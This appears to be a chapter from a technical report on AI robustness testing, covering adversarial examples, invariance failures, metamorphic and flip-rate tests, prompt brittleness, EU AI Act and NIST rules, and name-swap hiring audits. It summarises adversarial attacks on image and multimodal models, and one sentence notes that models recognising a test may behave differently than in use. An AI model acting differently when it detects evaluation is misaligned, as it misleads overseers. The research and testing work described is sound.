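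| Images | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

These were still the leading results in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The ImageNet limit permits changes with a total length of about 6, twice the largest radius in the earlier table of certificates. Making a model robust lowers its accuracy by less than the gap between the last two columns suggests, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage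 points on average, depending on the test.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90 percent on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited, perfect training images. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods don't improve.

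Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, have the same weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked models built on LLaVA, an open system that connects an image encoder to a language model. Their attack searches for the image change that makes the correct answer least likely, and it reduced the standard model's performance to near zero. A new encoder, adversarially trained on a huge collection of images and captions, raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by an average of 11.7 percent over earlier robust encoders. Adversarial training of the combined model added another 4.3 percent, but only when the encoder was already robust, and it reduced the standard model's performance both with and without an attack.

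Malik and colleagues also found a defence that takes little compute: transforming the image at random before the model processes it. This made the standard model's robustness close to that of the robust models, but the attacker in this test didn't know about the transformations. The models were small and the attacks used their weights, so the results are weak evidence about the leading closed models.

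### When the output should have changed

A tiny change to an image can alter an ordinary network's answer, while an enormous one can leave it the same. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for instance, a cat with more than 90 percent confidence, though it still looked like noise. By one measure, the images that the network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If every class fills nearly the whole space of images, any photograph lies close to every wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have classes that varied in fewer directions, but even the most robust networks had about 250. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust.

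Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named the second problem in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains 1,000 numbers that determine the class probabilities and many others that do not affect them. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The classifier was about as accurate as standard networks of the time, and they searched for similar failures in one of those networks and found them.

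They placed no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this makes the attack trivial if only the model's final decision counts. Given a picture of an 8, an attacker could pick an unrelated 3 that the model mistakes for an 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore define both failures with the same distance limit, starting from an image x that the model classifies correctly. Here x* is the altered image, f(x) is the model's label, and O(x) is the true label, in practice the one people give.

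| | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label | Changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) |
| True label | Assumed to stay the same: O(x*) = O(x) | Changes to another valid label: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |
| Size of the change | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε |

A computer can find the first kind on its own, but confirming the second requires someone to look at the picture.

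### Why no simple distance will do

Invariance-based examples could not exist within the limit if all changes there preserved the true label. One way to achieve this would be to use a distance that tracks the label, so that every picture of a 3 is closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could store a single example of each digit and label any new picture by its nearest example without ever making a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could set the distance between two pictures to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

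If the measure of distance between images doesn't fully match human perception, making a model robust to harmless changes to some images also makes it ignore changes that matter. Suppose at least 20 pixels of a certain 3 must change before people would read it as a 5. Shifting the 3 slightly to one side might change 60 pixels, though people would still read it as a 3. A model that is robust only to changes of fewer than 20 pixels may misread the shifted 3, but one that is robust to changes of up to 60 pixels must call the 5 a 3.

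The proof doesn't rule out a cautious limit set below the smallest change that alters any picture's true label. Stability within such a limit is harmless in itself, but an experiment is needed to find out whether training for it also makes the model ignore larger changes.

### Digits that changed for people

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large changes. For a given digit, their program searched the training set for a different digit that matched it most closely after a slight rotation or shift. It then altered the first picture to look more like the second, within a limit. One limit applied to the number of altered pixels, and the successful changes altered about 26 on average. The other allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on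 a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The program made 100 pictures for each setting. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Change | Made by | Pictures that became another digit for people |
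|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A small number of pixels | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The researchers then tested models on the pictures whose label had changed. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33 percent of those made with the 0.3 limit, while a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed with them on none. On the pictures with a few altered pixels, the figures were 80 and 56 percent. Every robust model did worse than the ordinary network, and models trained for larger changes did worse than those trained for smaller ones. Even training with a limit below 0.1 made a model worse on these pictures. The samples were small, but the pattern held for both kinds of limit.

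They also tested a certified model, whose designers had proved that, for 87 percent of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 pictures the program made within this limit, the model gave the original label 96 percent of the time. It agreed with people on about 60 percent of them (60 in the paper's introduction, 63 in its results section). On the 50 handmade pictures it agreed with people on 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten digits.

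A model that never changed its answer would produce almost exactly these figures. People saw a new digit in 37 percent of the program's pictures and 88 percent of the handmade ones, so the original answer was still right for 63 and 12 percent. The proof was correct, but some changes within the limit had changed the right answer. Since the researchers made the pictures to change the digit, the percentages don't estimate how often this would happen by accident.

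*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how a guarantee can go wrong in this way. Its classifier first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If a picture is already pure black and white, changing its pixels by up to 0.4 cannot affect the output. But a person can easily see a dark grey stroke on a black background, and a few such strokes can turn a 1 into a 4.

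Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because the test digits are so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but it would help little with handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits to make such shortcuts less useful. This improved agreement with people, but models trained to be robust to large changes still did worse than the ordinary network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method had yet reduced invariance-based failures while preserving the usual kind of robustness.

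The definition of perturbation robustness uses "small" as a stand-in for "label-preserving", but a small change can alter the correct label. A model can then gain robustness score for keeping a label that no longer fits, or lose it for changing its answer when people would change theirs.

### Photographs

Tramèr and colleagues argued from examples, without a human study, that the problem extends to photographs. In one example, they replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of length 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible. A model robust to all changes of that length would have to give both photographs the same label. However, 19 is about three times the current ImageNet limit, so present-day models are not yet robust enough for this example to apply to them.

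Bartoldson and colleagues provide better evidence at a limit in actual use, 8/255 (about 0.03), which is roughly a tenth of the limits in the digit experiment. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent on CIFAR-10, so it misclassified 2,629 test images under attack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels.

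In 39 percent of the 727 images, the model and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The benchmark counts these answers as model failures, although the model's output changed in the same way as human judgement. Excluding all 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49 percent, so they explain only a small part of the gap to 100 percent.

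If people labeled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90 percent. That matches the level where the fitted curves flatten out, but the agreement may be partly luck. All three people belonged to the research team, and they also mislabeled some of the unaltered versions of these tiny pictures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect on CIFAR-100, where changes within 8/255 made a house look like a road and the sea like a mountain, but it doesn't count how often this happened.

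Larger changes to images reveal more disagreement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet models labeled differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten per picture. The four models involved agreed with people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

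The four models' average of 50 percent follows from the design, because whenever one model of a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree. More informatively, no single model did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other robust models, which had no role in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The pictures test what a model does outside the region that adversarial training covers, because they were not small edits of photographs.

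*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies a related failure, in which large changes make an image unrecognisable but leave the model's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network stayed 100 percent accurate when a second network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5 percent of the images. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and model accuracy. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. These images fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition because they have no new correct label, and the model should report them as unrecognisable.

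### Five-legged animals

Multimodal models also show excessive invariance when the edit is easy to see. Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) built *CounterCount*, a set of image pairs in which one image shows an ordinary subject and the other shows it with an unusual number of some feature, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9 percent of the ordinary images and 97.5 percent of the unusual ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary images and 49.5 percent on the unusual ones, and most of their wrong answers were the usual number for the subject.

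The cause seems to differ from that in the digit experiments. The robust digit models ignored changes because engineers had trained them to resist small alterations, while the multimodal models relied on what is normally true of rabbits. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models' internal activations partly contained the evidence needed for the right count, but the models made too little use of it.

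The failure also occurs with yes-or-no questions. In a test reported in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five were right about every original image, but they averaged 25.11 percent on edited images, such as a five-legged puma, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a separate counting test, removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, which suggests that a familiar setting contributes to the error.

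*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers on each original image and on an edited version of it. A small model, Qwen-3B, gave the right count for 138 original images. After an edit changed the right count, it repeated its old answer, now wrong, for 131 of them. The model would score 95 percent on a stability test that measured only whether the output stayed the same.

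## Reliability tests that change an input and compare the outputs

In the digit experiments, people had to relabel every altered picture. That is too much work for tests with many thousands of inputs, and sometimes nobody knows the right label. A bank, for instance, can't tell whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Software engineers have long had the same problem with programs whose correct output nobody can work out independently. Their solution is metamorphic testing, in which they run the program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be.

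The sine of 50 degrees equals the sine of 130 degrees, so a program that returns 0.77 for one and 0.71 for the other must be wrong at least once, and a tester can see this without knowing the true value. But a program that returns 0.71 for both passes the test even though both answers are wrong. Similarly, if a bank's model gives different decisions when an applicant's job is entered as "driver" and as "drivr", something is wrong whether or not the applicant would repay.

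The statistical patterns that follow from invariance appear in ordinary data. But a metamorphic test needs pairs of inputs, so someone has to write the edits that create them and check that the edits work as intended.

### Building a test in five steps

Suppose a language model reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse", and the bank wants to know whether typos affect its decisions.

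1. Choose the edit. The tester takes 1,000 past applications and swaps two neighbouring letters in each job title. Making only one kind of edit at a time makes it easier to see what caused a failure.
2. Check that the edit preserves the meaning. Most swaps produce an obvious typo, but some produce another real word, such as "diary" from "dairy". Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept an edit if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit, and three experts labelled another 35 for the riskiest edits. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, all crucial information survived.
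3. Run both versions with the same settings. The tester should also run the original a second time, to see how much the output varies without any edit.
4. Score the pairs. With a language model, a program first has to extract the decision from a piece of text. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) cites an argument that rigid answer matching may inflate some reports of sensitivity to wording. If the program accepts "B" but not "The answer is B", a harmless change of format counts as a change of answer.
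5. Compare the result with a threshold. The bank should set it before seeing the results, and it should depend on the harm that a wrong decision does.

### Expecting no change, or a change in a known direction

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. Its invariance tests make edits that should not affect the output, while its directional tests make edits that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. CheckList also includes simple sentences with known answers, because comparing outputs can't show that a model understands the word "not".

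The table shows how often three commercial sentiment services failed such tests in late 2019. The services have changed since then, so the figures are only of historical interest.

| Edit | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | No change | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Replace a person's name | No change | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Replace a place name | No change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
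| Add a negative phrase | Not more positive (by over 0.1) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

A model that gives every tweet the same score passes all four tests, including the directional one, which only checks that the score doesn't move in the wrong direction. To catch excessive invariance, a tester needs an edit that must change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues used such edits on a task in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. If a tester replaces "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions, the answer should stay the same, but if the tester replaces a name in only one of two duplicate questions, they no longer mean the same thing.

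BERT failed 11.8 percent of the tests that changed both questions and 35.1 percent of those that changed only one. RoBERTa, a similar model, failed 9.4 and 30.1 percent. Both models were about 91 percent accurate on the standard test set, but they wrongly kept an answer about three times as often as they wrongly changed one. A model that always answers "not duplicates" would pass both tests, so even together they are not enough. Such a model would fail another CheckList test, which pairs a question with its own paraphrase and expects the answer "duplicates". BERT failed that test 69 percent of the time.

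In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### Typos and names in the same procedure

An invariance test works the same way whether the edit introduces a typo or changes a name. Two large evaluation projects therefore used one procedure to measure both robustness and fairness, changing only the list of edits.

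Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compared 30 language models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). To test robustness, they made edits such as changing capitalisation and adding common misspellings. To test fairness, they changed Standard American English to African American English and replaced words that indicate race or gender. They say this measures counterfactual fairness, but it is much closer to the simple name swap than to Kusner and colleagues' causal definition, because nothing else in the text changes to match.

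HELM scores both robustness and fairness by worst-case accuracy, which gives a model credit for a question only if it answers every edited version correctly. The most striking drop was on questions about stories, where TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, fell from 72.6 to 38.9 percent. This 34-point drop doesn't measure the effect of a typical typo, because testing more edits lowers the worst-case score even if no edit does any harm on average. For example, a model with a 90 percent chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would get all of five versions right only 59 percent of the time. The strong correlations that Liang and colleagues found between accuracy, robustness and fairness also result partly from how the scores are calculated, like the earlier correlation between accuracy and consistency.

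For two datasets, they could also use edits that changed the correct answer, because the datasets' creators had written such versions by hand. They point out that nobody has a general procedure for producing these edits and their new answers, which is one reason tests for excessive invariance are rarer.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures robustness by adding typos, scanning errors and punctuation changes, and fairness by swapping names, pronouns and gendered nouns. Each score is the share of predictions that stay the same, whether or not they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after an edit therefore gets full credit under Dynaboard's scoring, but no credit under HELM's.

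The combined score gives half its weight to performance and divides the rest among fairness, robustness, speed and memory use.

| Model | Performance | Fairness | Robustness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| Same answer every time | 35.93 | 100 | 100 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

FastText, a small and simple classifier, performed 17 points better than a program that ignored its input, but it ranked below that program.

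Ma and colleagues also checked some of their edits by hand. One edit changed "Mothers should nurse at night" to "Fathers should nurse at night", in a task where the model had to judge whether this followed from a sentence about breast infections. The right answer may well change with that edit. They found three such problems in 122 sentences, which they considered rare. But that is 2.5 percent, so if a model's flip rate on such data is 3 percent, most of those flips could be correct.

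### Whether a result holds for neighbouring sentences

A tester sees only the sentences in the test set, and a model that is stable on one of them may be unstable on another that is nearly identical. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, searched for such cases with models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their method has three steps:

1. It takes a review and a pair of synonyms, such as "film" and "movie".
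2. It changes up to six other words in the review to produce natural sentences nearby. These may mean something different from the original.
3. It swaps the synonyms in each new sentence and checks whether the prediction flips.

In one example, a review compares a film to a bad high-school production of "grease". After the method replaced "grease" with "musicals", swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" changed the prediction from 60 percent negative to 67 percent positive.

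Some of the models had been trained to resist synonym swaps. Attacks on the original reviews succeeded 23.0 to 71.6 percent of the time against two of these models, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The search found a vulnerable neighbour for about 96 percent of reviews, after changing 1.3 words on average. A stable prediction on one sentence is therefore weak evidence that predictions on similar sentences are stable.

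However, the search looks for the worst neighbour and doesn't estimate how often a typical one fails. Some of the synonyms are also poor, such as "unhealthy". When people rated 100 of the vulnerable sentences, the swap left their judgement of the sentiment unchanged in only 71 percent, compared with 85 percent for the original reviews. In some of the remaining cases, the model's changed prediction may have been correct.

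Zhang and colleagues measured bias as an average rather than a worst case. The test set contained only two suitable reviews with the word "actor". Changing the word to "actress" made the predictions slightly more negative on average for these two reviews, but more positive on average for 141,780 neighbouring sentences. This reversal shows that one can conclude little from two pairs. It is less dramatic than it sounds, though, because the researchers had deliberately picked reviews on which the model showed almost no bias, and all the new sentences came from the same two reviews.

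### Thirty flips in a thousand pairs

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 pairs and the decision differs in 30 of them, a flip rate of 3 percent. A different 1,000 applications would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or 0.54 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 1.9 to 4.1 percent. If the bank had set a limit of 2 percent, it could not tell from this test whether the model meets it. Even with no flips in 1,000 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent.

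This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the bank had instead made ten misspellings of each of 100 applications, and all 30 flips came from three people whose scores were close to the cutoff. The result is then effectively 3 flips out of 100, and the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models set priorities, allows for this by treating related prompts as a cluster when computing its intervals.

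The flip rate also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the edit replaces a man's name with a woman's. If 15 approvals become refusals and 15 refusals become approvals, the approval rate is the same for both sets of names. Neither group loses, but 30 people get an arbitrary decision, which the equal approval rates hide, as they did for the bus drivers and nurses. (The interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about −1.1 to 1.1 points, so a small bias against one group is also still possible.)

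If 25 approvals become refusals and only 5 refusals become approvals, the flip rate is still 3 percent, but the approval rate is 2 points lower with women's names. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the pairs that changed to check whether chance could plausibly explain the split. If each flip were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tests. The bank therefore has good evidence of a directional bias. It should report both the total number of flips and how many went in each direction.

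### Running the same prompt twice

A language model may give two different answers to the same prompt. It normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token. Even then, outputs can vary, for reasons that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other requests on the server and with how the chip schedules its work. Occasionally, the tiny difference changes which token is most likely.

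The flip rate between two runs of an identical prompt is the noise floor. If an applicant has probability p of approval on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent for p = 0.9. Suppose a typo lowers the probability of approval to 0.8. The decisions with and without the typo then differ with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26 percent. A tester who ran each version once might blame the typo for all of these flips, although the rate would have been 18 percent without any edit. A better test runs each version many times and compares the approval rates, which here differ by 10 points.

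Suppose the bank finds 30 flips between the original and edited applications, and 20 between two runs of the originals. The difference is one percentage point, but its interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points if we treat the two counts as independent, so the typos may have had no effect.

Two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable, so noise alone is equally likely to flip a decision in either direction. The 15 flips each way in the example above could therefore all be noise, but a split of 25 to 5 is very unlikely to come from noise alone. The applicants whose decisions flip may not care about the cause, since a loan that depends on how busy the server was is as arbitrary as one that depends on a name. But the bank needs to know the cause, because making the model less sensitive to names would not prevent flips caused by noise.

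Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency in AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and spring 2026, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting, so some of those models' variation may come from random sampling. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

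Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Accuracy improved greatly over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

Vague instructions explain some of the inconsistency. An agent can fail by choosing a reasonable interpretation of the task that the test doesn't accept. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) rewrote instructions to make the criteria for success explicit and used McNemar's test to compare the results with those from the original instructions. For GPT-5, Claude and Kimi, more tasks went from unreliably to reliably solved than the reverse. Adding missing information should change what an agent does,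 so these changes aren't robustness failures.

### Rewording, reformatting and irrelevant additions

Older language models could be very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 percent with its worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with its best. More recently, Romanou and colleagues applied meaning-preserving edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of edits, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the most harmful edit in the group, averaged over the benchmarks.

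| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Symbols or blank space around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing had become nearly harmless for most of these models. This result differs sharply from the 45-point gap, although the two studies used different benchmarks and measures. It may also overstate the models' robustness a little, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and other models may process a language model's wording more easily than a person's. Damage to the words themselves still reduced performance, even for the largest models. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since people also make more mistakes when letters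 or words are missing, but the study has no human scores for comparison.

The commercial models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer versions. GPT-5 also ran with little reasoning, which probably worsened its results. But reasoning did not remove the problem for Claude Opus 4.5. Under three of the most harmful edits to words, it lost an average of 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it first reasoned step by step. Combining edits could do much more harm, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to about 45 percent.

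A drop in average accuracy hides changes that cancel out, so Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into two parts:

Var(correct) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

A model's brittleness is the share of its total variance in correctness that lies within questions, across versions of the same question. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of all versions correctly, so each has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The first always fails on the same fifth of the questions, so all its variance lies between questions and its brittleness is 0. The second gets every question right in eight out of ten versions, so all its variance lies within questions and its brittleness is 1. Brittleness was about one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each version ran only once, so these values include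 the noise floor, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

The same caution applies to their finding that a single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. The ranking changes whenever any two models swap places, and noise alone can cause a swap between models that are nearly tied. The finding is still a good reason not to trust a lead of one or two points on a benchmark.

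Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more sensitive to the user's wording than to changes in their technical environment. When the researchers renamed fields in a database, changed date formats and made tools fail at random, most models did almost as well as before. Results varied much more when the researchers reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. The latest models were only modestly better at handling the reworded instructions.

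Their measure divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and counts any ratio above 1 as 1, which biases the result slightly downward. If rewording had no effect and chance moved the ratio up or down by about 5 percent, the average would be about 0.98 instead of 1, because the cap removes increases but not decreases. One of the two benchmarks also has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. Some rewordings also changed a task's difficulty. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version has the same answer but is easier because it mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

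Some behaviour seems stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* asked models which of two things to deal with first, for example an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. Four models answered 262 prompts and their paraphrases, with four runs of each version. None showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living creature first, though opposite changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out in this overall rate.

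Irrelevant facts can harm a model's performance more than irrelevant wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes earlier work that added irrelevant, stereotyped details about patients to medical exam questions and found that some models were highly sensitive to details that would not mislead a doctor. The commercial models in the *Brittlebench* table lost 1.56 and 4.75 points when text was added, but the added text was mostly personas and emotional phrases, which are easier to ignore than a plausible symptom.

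Models that recognise a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use. Benchmark questions with scrambled letters are easy to recognise as tests, so a bank should also build input pairs from real applications.

### What the AI Act and NIST require

Official requirements are far less specific than these tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which would include a clerk's typo or a failed database query. The article covers deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity, including inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

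These obligations don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. The law firm VdA reports that the new date for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Under the framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable and document the limits of that evidence. As with other definitions based on performance, a system can meet this one even when some of its outputs flip, if the flips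 cancel out. Neither NIST nor Article 15 sets a maximum flip rate, so the bank has to choose one and justify it.

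## Audits that change a person's name, sex, race or accent

Economists were changing the names on job applications long before language models existed. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned names. They reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) that white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 percent. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between white-sounding and Black-sounding names.

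An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the economists could only compare averages over many applications. They never learned what a particular employer would have done with the other name. A language model has no access to the previous request unless the tester includes it, so a tester can submit each application twice, changing only the name, and count how many decisions change.

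### Invented cases, edited documents and real records

The easiest way to get test inputs is to invent them. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had a language model write 70 scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. They then filled in different ages, sexes and races, and measured how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer "yes", which was always the outcome the person wanted. On this test, known as DiscrimEval, the model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. The effects were mostly smaller when a name conveyed the person's sex and race than when the text stated them.

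Testers who invent their cases can control every detail, but the cases are short, so a demographic label makes up a large part of the information the model has about the person. The model also answers only yes or no, and Demir and colleagues caution that such results may not carry over to the longer answers that most people ask for.

Other testers start from real documents and swap details in them. A real résumé or medical record contains the kind of varied information a model would process in practice, so the test shows whether the name still affects the output alongside everything else. The edit can leave contradictions, though, such as a man's name on a résumé that lists a women's football scholarship.

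A third approach leaves the documents as they are and looks at how a model treats the people in them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a production hiring model on real résumés in which software had masked the personal information. Analysts of such data often compute an impact ratio, which is 0.8 if a model selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women. The masked names can't have caused that gap, but wording that hints at sex or a real difference in experience might have, and analysts can't tell which from the ratio alone. They can use the ratio to see who gets selected in practice, and a name swap to test whether the name made the difference.

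### Fourteen models as hiring managers

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the field experiments as closely as they could. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in first and last name. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time. This gave 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for sex.

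GPT-3.5, released in 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had the largest gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.7 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

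The results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

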